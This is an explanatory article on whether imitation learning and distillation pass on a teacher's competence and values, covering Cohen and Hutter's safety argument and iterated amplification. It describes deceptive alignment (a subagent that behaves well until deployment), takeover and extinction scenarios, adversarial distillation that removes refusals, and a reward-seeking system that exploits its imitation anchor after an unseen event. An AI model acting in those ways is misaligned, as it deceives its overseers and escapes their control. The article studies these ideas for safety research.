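# Imitation learning from a superior teacher: whether copying a more capable agent passes on its abilities and its values

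## What imitation from a better teacher is

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training an AI system to reproduce another agent's behaviour. The agent being copied is the *teacher* (called the "expert" in many papers), and the system in training is the *student*. Developers usually pick a teacher that does the task better than the student.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained compact models from the Qwen and Llama families to predict reasoning written by R1, its large language model that reasons in writing before it answers (Hugging Face, *Distillation in 2026 (so far)*, 2026). A small model could be trained in the same way on transcripts from a teacher that mostly solves problems, but sometimes turns a request down and sometimes admits that it doesn't know the answer. The small model would learn to write similar text. It might also become as able as its teacher, but that wouldn't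 imply that it pursues the same things, nor would pursuing the same things imply that it is as able. If it did pursue the same things, it would turn down the same requests and admit the same ignorance in situations that no transcript covered.

### Policies and behaviour cloning

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The probability that policy π assigns to action a in situation x is usually written π(a | x). For a driver, the situation is the road ahead and the action is a turn of the wheel. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Two agents with the same policy behave alike, even if they work differently inside.

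*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to copy a policy. The developer records the teacher at work and trains the student, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict what the teacher did in each recorded situation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write down the version that practitioners mostly use. Given n recordings of H steps each, the student becomes the policy, out of all those it can represent, that makes this sum smallest:

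Σᵢ Σₕ log( 1 / π(aₕⁱ | xₕⁱ) )

Here xₕⁱ is the situation at step h of recording i, and aₕⁱ is the action the teacher took there. The sum is called the *log loss*. If the student gave the teacher's action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.11 to the sum (in natural logarithms). If the student gave it 0.01, the step adds about 4.6, so training penalizes the student most for giving the teacher's action a very low probability.

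The sum doesn't measure whether the teacher's action was good or what the teacher was trying to achieve. Foster and colleagues allow the teacher to be any policy, including a poor one, but they mostly assume that it is *realisable*, meaning that the student can reproduce it exactly. A small network learning from a large teacher may well break that assumption.

Foster and colleagues point out that language models are trained on text with the same loss. In this sense, a model that learns to predict the next word of a physics textbook is cloning the person who wrote it.

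### Distillation and temperature

A recording shows only the action the teacher took. When the teacher is a neural network, the developer can often also read off the probability it gave to every action it might have taken. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs or output probabilities of another. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Averaging the predictions of many networks gives better answers than one network does, but it takes too much computation to run for large numbers of users, so Hinton and his colleagues wanted a single small network that generalised the way the whole collection did.

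They argue for using probabilities because the ones a good classifier assigns to wrong answers carry information. For a picture of a BMW, it gives "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. A student that sees only the label "BMW" doesn't learn this difference.

The trouble is that a confident teacher gives the wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by softening the probabilities. A classifier first computes a raw score zᵢ for each class i, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

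qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the *temperature*, which is normally 1. A higher value spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose the teacher's logits for a picture of a BMW are 8, 4 and 0.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 8 | 98.2% | 66.5% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.03% | 9.0% |

At T = 1 the probabilities in the second and third rows are negligible. At T = 4 the order of the classes is unchanged, but the probabilities are now large enough to show the student that trucks resemble BMWs more than carrots do. The student trains at the same raised temperature and uses T = 1 after training. Developers can also train it on correct labels where they have them. They then multiply the softened part of the loss by T², because its gradients shrink by roughly that factor as the temperature rises.

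Hinton and colleagues trained a small student network to imitate a larger teacher on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 errors on the test images. The student made 146 with ordinary training, but 74 when it also had to match the teacher's softened probabilities at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected one parameter, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It had learned from the teacher's probabilities which other digits looked somewhat like a 3. This is a small, old experiment on a simple task, but it shows that a student can learn something that no single training example displays.

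Matching the teacher's probabilities requires access to its internals, or at least to its full output distribution. Training on the teacher's text, as DeepSeek did with R1's reasoning, requires only the text, so it also works when someone else owns and runs the teacher.

### Two ways to measure the distance

A student that can't match its teacher exactly has to miss in some direction, and the training objective decides which. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which says how far one probability distribution is from another. Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The measure isn't symmetric, so it comes in two forms:

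- Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)
- Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Forward KL averages over what the teacher does, and becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher does often. Reverse KL averages over what the student does, and becomes very large if the student often does something the teacher almost never would. Both are zero when the two distributions are identical.

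An invented example shows how far the two can differ. A teacher has two good answers to a question, gives each about half the time, and very rarely gives a bad one. It has two weak students, and neither can copy this pattern exactly.

| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good answer | 0.49 | 0.96 | 1/3 |
| Second good answer | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1/3 |
| Bad answer | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1/3 |
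| Forward KL | | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Student B has the lower forward KL. It still gives both good answers, but it gives the bad one about seventeen times as often as the teacher does. Student A has the lower reverse KL. It is as reliable as the teacher but almost never gives one of the good answers. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates the same contrast with a two-peaked teacher and a student that can form only one peak. Minimizing forward KL spreads the student across both peaks, while minimizing reverse KL places it on one of them.

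Behaviour cloning minimises forward KL, because its expected log loss equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change. Classical distillation also uses the forward form, while many recent methods for language models use the reverse form and often report better results, according to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026). *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that the narrowing effect of reverse KL can disappear, or even turn into its opposite, when the gap between student and teacher is large enough, although its experiments with large language models found no such reversal on average.

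### Who the teacher is

The most familiar teacher is a human expert. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that imitating people is a dominant way of training machine learning systems, and that researchers overlook this because they don't usually describe their work that way. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled their pictures, translation systems copy translators, and speech recognition systems copy transcribers. His main exceptions were reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward, and game-playing programs, which optimise for winning. He noted, though, that a recent Go program had learned by copying expert play.

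A teacher can also be an ordinary agent with extra help. A person with a week to think and a good research assistant will answer better than the same person in five minutes, and a student can learn to give the slow answer quickly. *Amplification* means making a stronger teacher by giving a trusted agent more time, more copies of itself or better tools. Hugging Face describes a similar method that the company Cursor uses for its coding model Composer 2.5. Cursor inserts a hint about the desired behaviour into the model's input, treats the model with the hint as the teacher, and trains the model without the hint to match it. Teacher and student begin as the same network, so the teacher is better only because it has the hint.

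The teacher can also be a stronger AI model. It may be larger than the student, as with Google's Gemma 3, but it doesn't have to be. Many developers now train separate copies of one *base model* (a pretrained network with its particular weights) to excel at mathematics, coding and so on, then distil these specialists into a single student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than ten such teachers, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports twelve. Both use reverse KL and on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

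Frontier developers routinely used distillation to build their models in 2026. It is also common well outside those companies. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, found that the practice had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry.

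### Competence and values

*Competence* is how well an agent does at a task, by some measure that an evaluator chooses. In imitation theory, the student's shortfall in competence is its *regret*, J(teacher) − J(student), where J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns on the task. A student has inherited the teacher's competence at that task if its regret is close to zero on new instances of the task. Only the evaluator needs the reward, which the student never observes during training.

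When the shortfall isn't zero, the share of the gap that the student has closed is often more informative. Hinton and colleagues distilled ten speech recognition networks into one. A single network with ordinary training classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, the ten together classified 61.1%, and the distilled network classified 60.8%, closing 1.9 points of the 2.2-point gap. Such a figure applies to only one task, since a student can close the whole gap in arithmetic and almost none of it in medicine. According to the Reuters review, distillation in general preserves selected skills without reproducing a leading model's full capabilities.

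*Values* here are the stable dispositions that determine what an agent pursues, including in situations it was not trained on. The definition does not require inner experience. Suppose a student learns from the transcripts of a scrupulous tax adviser. If its calculations are as accurate as the adviser's, it has inherited the adviser's competence. Whether it has also inherited the adviser's scruples depends on what it does when a client asks for help hiding income, or when a false answer would please the client and nobody would check. If the transcripts contain many such requests, a matching refusal is weak evidence, because the student may have learned only what to write after requests worded like that. The evidence would be stronger if the student kept choosing as the adviser would when the request took an unfamiliar form, when the stakes were higher, or when honesty meant failing at the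 task.

If a student's policy equalled the teacher's in every possible situation, the distinction would make little practical difference. But training compares the two only in the situations it covers, and even there the match is approximate. What the student does elsewhere depends on how it generalises, and its skills and dispositions may generalise differently. A teacher can also pass on a trait through data with no meaningful connection to it, an effect known as subliminal learning.

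Developers already treat skill and conduct as things they can teach separately. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one teacher for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversational behaviour. The type of task determines which teacher supervises the student. This division describes only how the developers organised the training. Behaving helpfully and safely on the training tasks is also a weaker condition than having values in the sense above.

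The opposite concern is that a student will acquire its teacher's skills without its values. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that someone could train a second model on a frontier model's outputs, giving it the original's cybersecurity abilities, and that it might then help with attacks the original would have refused to assist. Part of this risk has little to do with values, because some of a commercial model's safeguards are separate filters, which a student shouldn't be expected to learn from the text they let through. The model's own refusals are more relevant to whether values transfer, because they come from its policy, and a student could in principle copy them or fail to.

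There are three main views on where imitation learning leads. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system trained to imitate humans, however advanced, would probably not cause human extinction. Supporters of amplification believe that people can start with an agent they trust, use it to build a somewhat better teacher, train a student on that teacher, and repeat the process without losing that trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, believes that a system that has learned to predict a wise and benevolent agent need not be wise or benevolent itself.

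## The argument that a copy of a good agent will be good

If people trust someone to do a job, they should also trust a perfect copy of that person to do it. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano describes a copycat, a system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Its main advantage, he writes, is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". A user can be confident that it won't plan to take over the world, "unless that's what you would do in its place". Nobody has to list possible disasters in advance or write down what the user values, and Christiano considers the protection exceptionally simple and robust.

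A user is never in a machine's position, so it isn't obvious what there is to copy. Christiano proposes letting the user operate the machine by remote control. The user sends commands in the same format the machine will later produce, and the student learns to predict them from the machine's sensor readings. If the user would be bad at the task, the student can copy a user who has help from other AI systems. Christiano still concluded that the approach was seriously flawed, because most real systems can't match a person exactly and their closest match may be a bad one.

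### Copies that are only approximately right

A student can fit its teacher very closely, as measured by the forward KL divergence that behaviour cloning minimises, and still do things the teacher never would. Suppose a teacher never takes a certain disastrous action, and its student takes it on average once in 10,000 decisions but otherwise matches the teacher. The forward KL is about 0.0001, which looks like an excellent fit, but the reverse KL is infinite. Over 10,000 decisions, the student has a 63% chance of taking the action at least once.

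Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a student that guards against this. It keeps a list of candidate models of the teacher and ranks them by how well they explain what the teacher has done so far. It discards those that are very improbable compared with the better ones. For each possible action, it then uses the lowest probability that any remaining candidate assigns:

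π_student(a | h) = min over remaining candidates π′ of π′(a | h)

Here h is everything that has happened so far. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the student asks the teacher to choose. If one candidate gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the student takes A with probability 0.6, takes B with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.3. The student never takes an action on its own if any remaining candidate gives that action probability 0.

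The main theorem is a version of Christiano's claim for imperfect copies. If an event would have been unlikely with the teacher acting the whole time, the theorem puts an upper limit on how likely it is with the student acting instead. This limit holds even where nobody can reset the environment after a mistake, and the student's requests for help become rare over time. In a toy simulation, the teacher chooses restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, the student asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

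The theorem assumes that the teacher's true policy is on the list of candidates and that the teacher remains available to answer. The exact method also takes too much computation to run on realistic problems, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. So in principle, a student that imitates imperfectly can still have the copycat's advantage, provided that it can tell when it doesn't know what the teacher would do. Ordinary behaviour cloning doesn't include that check.

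### The human track record

Cohen and Hutter apply the same idea to the worst case, in which an imitator gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. A preprint of their paper was circulating by April 2024, and Google DeepMind's page for it, dated November 2025, lists *AI Magazine* as the venue.

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans very probably wouldn't take control of humanity and then let everyone die. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well. They also argue that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should justify every step of the story, because training pushes the system towards being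 indistinguishable from a human, which is a safe target.

I think the burden-of-proof point is reasonable for conduct that training actually covers.

 

The argument is less persuasive for a situation in which the system could take over the world, because the training data contains no record of a human in that situation. Training can correct unhuman behaviour only if it appears during training. Unhuman behaviour that first appeared later would be easy to recognise, but that helps only if someone can still stop it.

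Cohen and Hutter reply to six objections. Two come from Yudkowsky and concern goal-directed parts inside a predictor. A third is Christiano's Cartesian Demon argument, which he considers only possibly correct. In this argument, a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data and will insert a well-timed "mistake" to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter answer that a simpler hypothesis explains the same data without these beings.

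### Learning to plan without human limits

The objection called Simplicity of Optimality comes from David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a student that predicts their decisions well has probably learned something like their planning process, but probably not exactly the same one. For instance, a person might plan only so far ahead, while the student infers a version with no such limit. Such a planner could have reasons to seek power that the person never had. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, and he noted that mistakes in imitating a person may turn out to be relatively harmless.

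As Cohen and Hutter restate the objection, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner that favours simple explanations may settle on the optimal version. They reply that the data contradict the optimal version, because the frightening kind of optimal behaviour involves taking over the world just to be sure, and no human has ever behaved like that. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from such a planner.

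They also consider a dataset in which people happen to act optimally in three contexts. A learner has to explain the whole dataset, and a model that plans optimally in those three contexts and like a human in most others would be oddly complicated. If a small change to the model would explain the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change.

This reply is strong against a student that treats people as perfect optimisers, since records of ordinary behaviour are full of laziness, distraction and restraint. It is weaker against Krueger's example. Suppose one person wants a comfortable income and another wants unlimited wealth. Both go to work and save money, and neither takes over the world, because neither can. Their records will differ in places, but the absence of a takeover doesn't help a student work out which of them it is copying. A student that confused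 the two might make few errors in training and then act very differently once it had more options than either person.

The reply also applies only to a student that has finished learning. A network could learn to plan before it learns how people limit their planning, and someone could deploy it at that stage.

### Acting out a story about AI

The Character Destiny objection is implicit in a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen. In the story, an AI that imitates human text comes to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It continues the way it predicts such stories go, so it takes control of humanity and causes human extinction. Branwen considers this scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

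Cohen and Hutter doubt the first step. The training text really comes from humans on Earth, so a good learner has little reason to prefer the hypothesis that it is inside a story, unless someone deliberately sets one up. Even then, they argue, the imitator would only write what a human author would write. Human authors don't know how to take over the world, so if one wrote such a story in a document connected to an internet terminal, the character's actions still wouldn't achieve a takeover.

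There is now some experimental evidence on the first step. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, and adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Further training after pretraining weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

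These scores come from fairly small models and are weak evidence about takeover. But they matter for the argument from the human track record, because when a model acts in the role of an AI, its conduct depends partly on what people have written about AIs, including fiction and speculation. We can't infer how those texts portray machines from the fact that no human has conquered the world. The experiment also suggests that developers can improve the model's conduct by adding better examples.

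Cohen and Hutter's second point, that human authors can't write a working plan, is more solid for a student that imitates human authors closely. But it depends on a limit to the student's ability, so it gives no reason to expect good conduct from a student that plans better than those authors. A plan that falls well short of conquest could also still do serious damage.

### An agent hiding inside the student

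*Deceptive alignment* means that a system behaves well in training because good behaviour serves some other goal of its own. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the possibility in 2019, mainly for systems that learn from rewards. Cohen and Hutter set out the corresponding objection for systems that learn by imitation.

Suppose training could produce either of two networks. The first works out what a human would do and outputs that. The second contains a subagent, a part that chooses actions to pursue a goal. The subagent represents the fact that it is in training and that unhuman outputs would change its parameters. It therefore has the network imitate humans perfectly until deployment, when it can pursue its goal. Both networks fit the training data equally well, so we can't distinguish them by measuring how well they imitate humans during training.

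Cohen and Hutter's first reply is that the subagent's supposed beliefs wouldn't arise naturally. Training favours a subagent only to the extent that it helps the network predict accurately. To do that, it needs a model of the computation it takes part in, which ends before the next parameter update. It doesn't need to represent itself as something that persists on a computer on Earth, or have any theory of what "it" is.

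Their second reply concerns *gradient descent*, which adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time to improve its predictions. The deceptive network must contain a part that predicts humans. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's output, and as they put it, "A rock could do that." Training should therefore replace the subagent with something that always approves, or put its parameters to better use. The subagent can't easily prevent this, because its only viable choice is to approve, which gives it no way to control how its parameters change.

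The first reply shows that the beliefs are unnecessary for prediction, but not that they won't form. A student that imitates people who write about machine learning has to model how developers train and deploy networks. Whether it would apply that knowledge to itself is an open question, and an argument about simplicity can't settle it.

The second reply gives a reason to expect that training erodes an idle subagent, but not how quickly. Once a network predicts well, the updates tend to become small, so a useless part might survive for a long time. Cohen and Hutter say that the argument is not conclusive and that it depends on the network's architecture. If the subagent and the predictor share parameters, the argument needs a more careful version, in which they compare the case to a network that learns to identify both images and music, then gradually loses its skill with music when trained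 only on images.

### Whether people refrain or merely can't

Vasco Grilo posted Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024. In the first reply, Matthew Barnett agreed that imitation learning is probably safe but found the argument weak and attacked its main premise. He wrote that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has ever been able to, so there are no data on what a person would do with that power. He thought some people would certainly use it to subjugate everyone else.

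Grilo defended the paper on several grounds. Most people have less and less use for additional resources, so someone with $10 million has little desire to take large risks to reach $10 trillion. People also usually gain power gradually, and a good imitator would do the same. There would probably be many imitators, which would limit what any one of them could do. Extinction would also kill a person's own family and friends and leave nobody to praise the person in charge.

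Barnett accepts that imitators would probably share the human reluctance to take very large risks, but he disputes that people lack the desire for enormous wealth. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without broad consent, if they could get and spend it. He believes imitators are safe because they won't have godlike powers, and he considers weakness an unsound basis for safety in the long run.

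Barnett is right that the first half of the argument mixes ability with motive. The second half holds up better, because he too is "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people wouldn't cause human extinction. So a faithful copy of an ordinary person, given vast power, would be unlikely to exterminate humanity but might well become a tyrant. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's main argument may suggest.

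Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, pointed out that the choice of person matters. Some religious extremists and radical environmentalists have called for mass death or a much smaller population, and a system that imitated them could be extremely dangerous. Grilo replied that such groups won't train the most powerful models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that wanting a smaller population is very different from being willing to kill. By answering this way, he concedes that a system that imitates a person is only as safe as that person.

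### When the imitator also learns from rewards

Cohen and Hutter exclude systems trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term. They consider those systems dangerous and want regulators to restrict them and treat imitation learners more lightly. The exclusion is broad, since Cohen, Bengio and colleagues described all the leading language models of 2024 as reinforcement learners that start from an imitator. Developers train the model on rewards and penalize reverse KL divergence from the original imitator to keep the model from drifting too far from human behaviour.

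With a perfect copy of a trusted person as the anchor, this penalty would keep anything the person almost never does unlikely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that it can fail when the anchor is a good but uncertain predictor of the person. Their proof relies on events that have never happened before:

1. Take any model that explains the person's past behaviour, and some simple event that has not yet occurred.
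2. A second model agrees with the first until the event, and afterwards chooses whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward.
3. No data from before the event can favour one model over the other. The second is only slightly more complicated, so an open-minded predictor has to give it some weight.

Suppose the second model takes 20 more bits to write down than the first. The predictor then gives it at least about one-millionth of the first model's weight. A system that only imitates would rarely follow the second model. A system that also seeks reward can wait for the event and then follow the second model every time, with a total KL divergence of about 20 bits however long it continues. More training data helps very little, because simple things that have never happened before keep occurring.

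The researchers also trained a system with rewards, using the language model Mixtral-8x7B as the anchor. The anchor tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained system exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that present systems are too weak to show the full failure. They propose anchoring instead to a student that asks for help when it is uncertain, like the one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed. So even if pure imitation of humans is safe, a system that starts as an imitator and then learns from rewards may not be.

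### A teacher more capable than any human

The optimistic argument has a general form that doesn't mention humans:

1. In the situations it meets, the student acts much as its teacher would.
2. The teacher would not do anything catastrophic in those situations.
3. So the student very probably won't either.

The first step can hold for any teacher, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorem covers any teacher whose policy is among the student's candidates. The second step depends on the teacher being human. When the teacher is a non-human agent more capable than any person, the argument supports only the conditional claim that a sufficiently faithful copy would behave well if the teacher would. This claim is useful because it means that accurate copying need not add much danger of its own, but it gives no reason to believe that the teacher would behave well.

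The facts that support the second step for humans don't carry over. No human has taken over the world, but that isn't evidence about what an agent able to do so would do. Grilo points to family and friends, who give people a reason to avoid extinction that a machine may lack. Barnett relied on the limits of human ability, which no longer apply if the student acquires the teacher's competence.

A new teacher could build its own track record. If it completed a million independent tasks without a disaster, the chance of a disaster would be at most about three in a million per task, with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to tasks like those in the record. A million safe answers to routine questions are weak evidence about what the teacher would do with its first opportunity to take control.

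Two of Cohen and Hutter's replies are also much weaker when the teacher is superhuman. They answered Krueger that human data don't look like the work of an optimal planner, but a superhuman teacher's data might. Krueger wrote that humans were just one example, and that his concern applied to any teacher that makes decisions by planning over a long horizon. They answered Branwen that human authors can't write a plan that works, but a superhuman teacher might be able to. In both cases, better imitation would make the student more dangerous if the teacher's aims were bad.

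Their argument that training erodes a hidden subagent is less affected, because it depends on how networks learn rather than on who the teacher is. But it applies to goals that arise in the student by accident, not to harmful goals that the student copies accurately from its teacher. The human track record would be more relevant to a stronger teacher consisting of people with more time and better tools than to one whose motives have no human source.

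## Building a better teacher out of one already trusted

A developer who wants a teacher more capable than any person, but with known values, could try to build one starting from a trusted person. That person answers questions with the help of several AI assistants, and a student learns to give the same answers without the help. Copies of the student then replace the assistants, so the person can answer harder questions, and the student learns from those answers too. If all goes well, each new teacher, made up of the person and the current assistants, is a little more capable than the last and still wants what the person wants.

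Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call this *iterated amplification* in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). It is also called iterated distillation and amplification, because the student distils what the team does. They designed it for tasks "beyond human scale", such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person can't demonstrate the right choice or reliably recognise it, and it could take ten years to find out how well a design worked.

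### The loop

Write H for the trusted person and X for the student. Amplify^H(X) is the team made up of H and several copies of X. Training involves four processes that run at the same time:

1. H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it. X answers the subquestion. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H writes a final answer A.
2. A second network, H′, learns to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers.
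3. H′ takes H's place in many more sessions, which produce a large set of pairs (Q, A).
4. X learns, by supervised learning, to produce A directly from Q.

H′ is there to save the person's time. X answers at random at first, so the team is then only as good as H alone. X then learns the easiest answers, which lets H answer slightly harder questions, and so on.

One of the paper's test tasks uses permutations. A permutation σ rearranges a set of numbers. Suppose it sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 back to 1. The question is where a number ends up after σ has acted on it k times, written σᵏ(x). H can look up what σ does once, and knows this rule (plus a similar one for odd powers):

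σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

To find σ²(1), H looks up two steps, from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5, and answers 5. X learns to give such answers directly. H can then find σ⁴(1) by asking X for σ²(1), which is 5, and for σ²(5), which is 4. Once X has learned fourth powers, H can use it twice to find eighth powers. The highest power they can find together doubles each time, while H's part stays as easy as it was at the start. X doesn't have to split up the question, and it may find a quite different method.

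In the transit example, H would ask about costs, risks and the needs of different passengers. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable. X has no reward function that defines a good answer, so it can learn what counts as one only from how H splits up questions and combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn H's values this way as it becomes competent.

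The experiments covered five toy problems, including permutations of up to 64 elements and shortest paths through a network of points. Iterated amplification learned them almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of H's decisions per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

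A short computer program played the part of H, and none of the tasks involved a value judgement. The results show that a student can learn to answer hard questions when its teacher can only split them into easier ones. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they aren't evidence that people can split up real problems. They also aren't evidence that X would learn anybody's values.

Researchers and developers have since used parts of this idea with language models. *EnsemW2S* (2024) combines several weak models, token by token, into a better supervisor for a stronger student, and reports significant improvements even on data unlike the training data. In 2026, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 by amplifying a teacher with hints and then copying it. Neither project tested whether a person's values would be preserved over many rounds.

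### The same loop in Hex and Go

The most impressive results come from board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) taught a network to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. In their method, *expert iteration*, the teacher is a *tree search*, a program that simulates thousands of continuations before it chooses a move. The student is the network, which picks a move immediately.

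The network first learned to copy a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move, and it became about as strong, winning 87 of 162 games against it. The researchers then used the network to steer the search towards promising moves. The steered search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Steering made each search take twice as long, but the extra time explains little of the gain, because doubling the simulations in the plain search raised its win rate to only 56%. The network could then copy this much stronger teacher. Students from late in training comfortably beat earlier teachers.

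Anthony and colleagues also compared two ways of copying the search. One network learned only the move the search chose, while another learned how the search divided its simulations among all the moves. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. This fits Hinton's argument for training on a teacher's full set of probabilities.

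DeepMind independently developed the same approach for Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned without any human games. Its network looks at a position and produces a probability pₐ for each move a, and a prediction v of who will win. A search guided by the network produces better move probabilities, πₐ. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises:

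(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network to predict the winner. The second is the behaviour-cloning loss, with the search's probabilities in place of a single recorded move. The third discourages large network weights θ. The improved network guides the next search, so AlphaGo Zero "becomes its own teacher" (DeepMind, 2017).

After 40 days of training, Silver and colleagues held a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move:

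| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which began by learning from human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network with search | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points, which by the usual formula means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. The student had become nearly as strong as a program that beat a European champion, but was still far weaker than its own teacher.

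In an earlier three-day run with a smaller network, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves. It matched human professionals' moves in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network. But when both played with search, AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of training. Copying a search that kept improving produced a much stronger player than copying people did.

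### Why Go doesn't test whether values survive

In Go, the rules determine who has won, and training can't change them. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. This is a poor way to win, and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. Silver and colleagues also let a new network generate training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. If a round of copying had left the network favoring captures over winning, the game results would have tended to correct this.

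Iterated amplification has no equivalent of z, the game result that AlphaGo Zero learns from, and Christiano and colleagues identify this as the key difference between their method and expert iteration. Instead, the human H judges which answers are good, with help from X, the model being trained. If X learns a slightly wrong standard, it will apply it when helping to produce the next round of training data. AlphaGo Zero is therefore strong evidence that the loop can build competence, but very weak evidence that it would preserve values.

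Yudkowsky imagines a Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs, but has no outside measure of who is winning. He argues that training a second network to jump straight to the first one's later conclusions would save time, but wouldn't make the system improve forever. He concludes that amplification works only to the extent that the original agent would become very smart if it could think for long enough. Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions they face.

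### The case for trusting each new round

The argument that values survive works by induction:

1. H is trustworthy, and the first assistants are too weak to do harm.
2. If the assistants are trustworthy, then H working with them is too.
3. If the team is trustworthy, then so is a student that learns to copy it.

If all three steps hold, every later student is trustworthy. The second step is about amplification and the third is about copying, so either could fail while the other holds.

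In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) defends the second step by considering where the process would end. With unlimited data, model size and training time, the student would behave like Christiano's HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a person who can consult other people, who can consult still more people, and so on, forming an enormous tree. Developers can choose these people and tell them how to work. Because the tree contains only humans, Hubinger hopes that all the planning would come from people, though he accepts that some might follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose.

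He doesn't take the third step for granted. In one of his proposals, H works with an earlier version of the model to inspect the new one for deception or other catastrophic behaviour. Together they are always at least as strong as any team the student has copied. The student could still become stronger than that team if it found a more efficient way to do the same work. Even a weaker student might be able to hide its deception if hiding is easier than detecting.

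### Good people in a bad system

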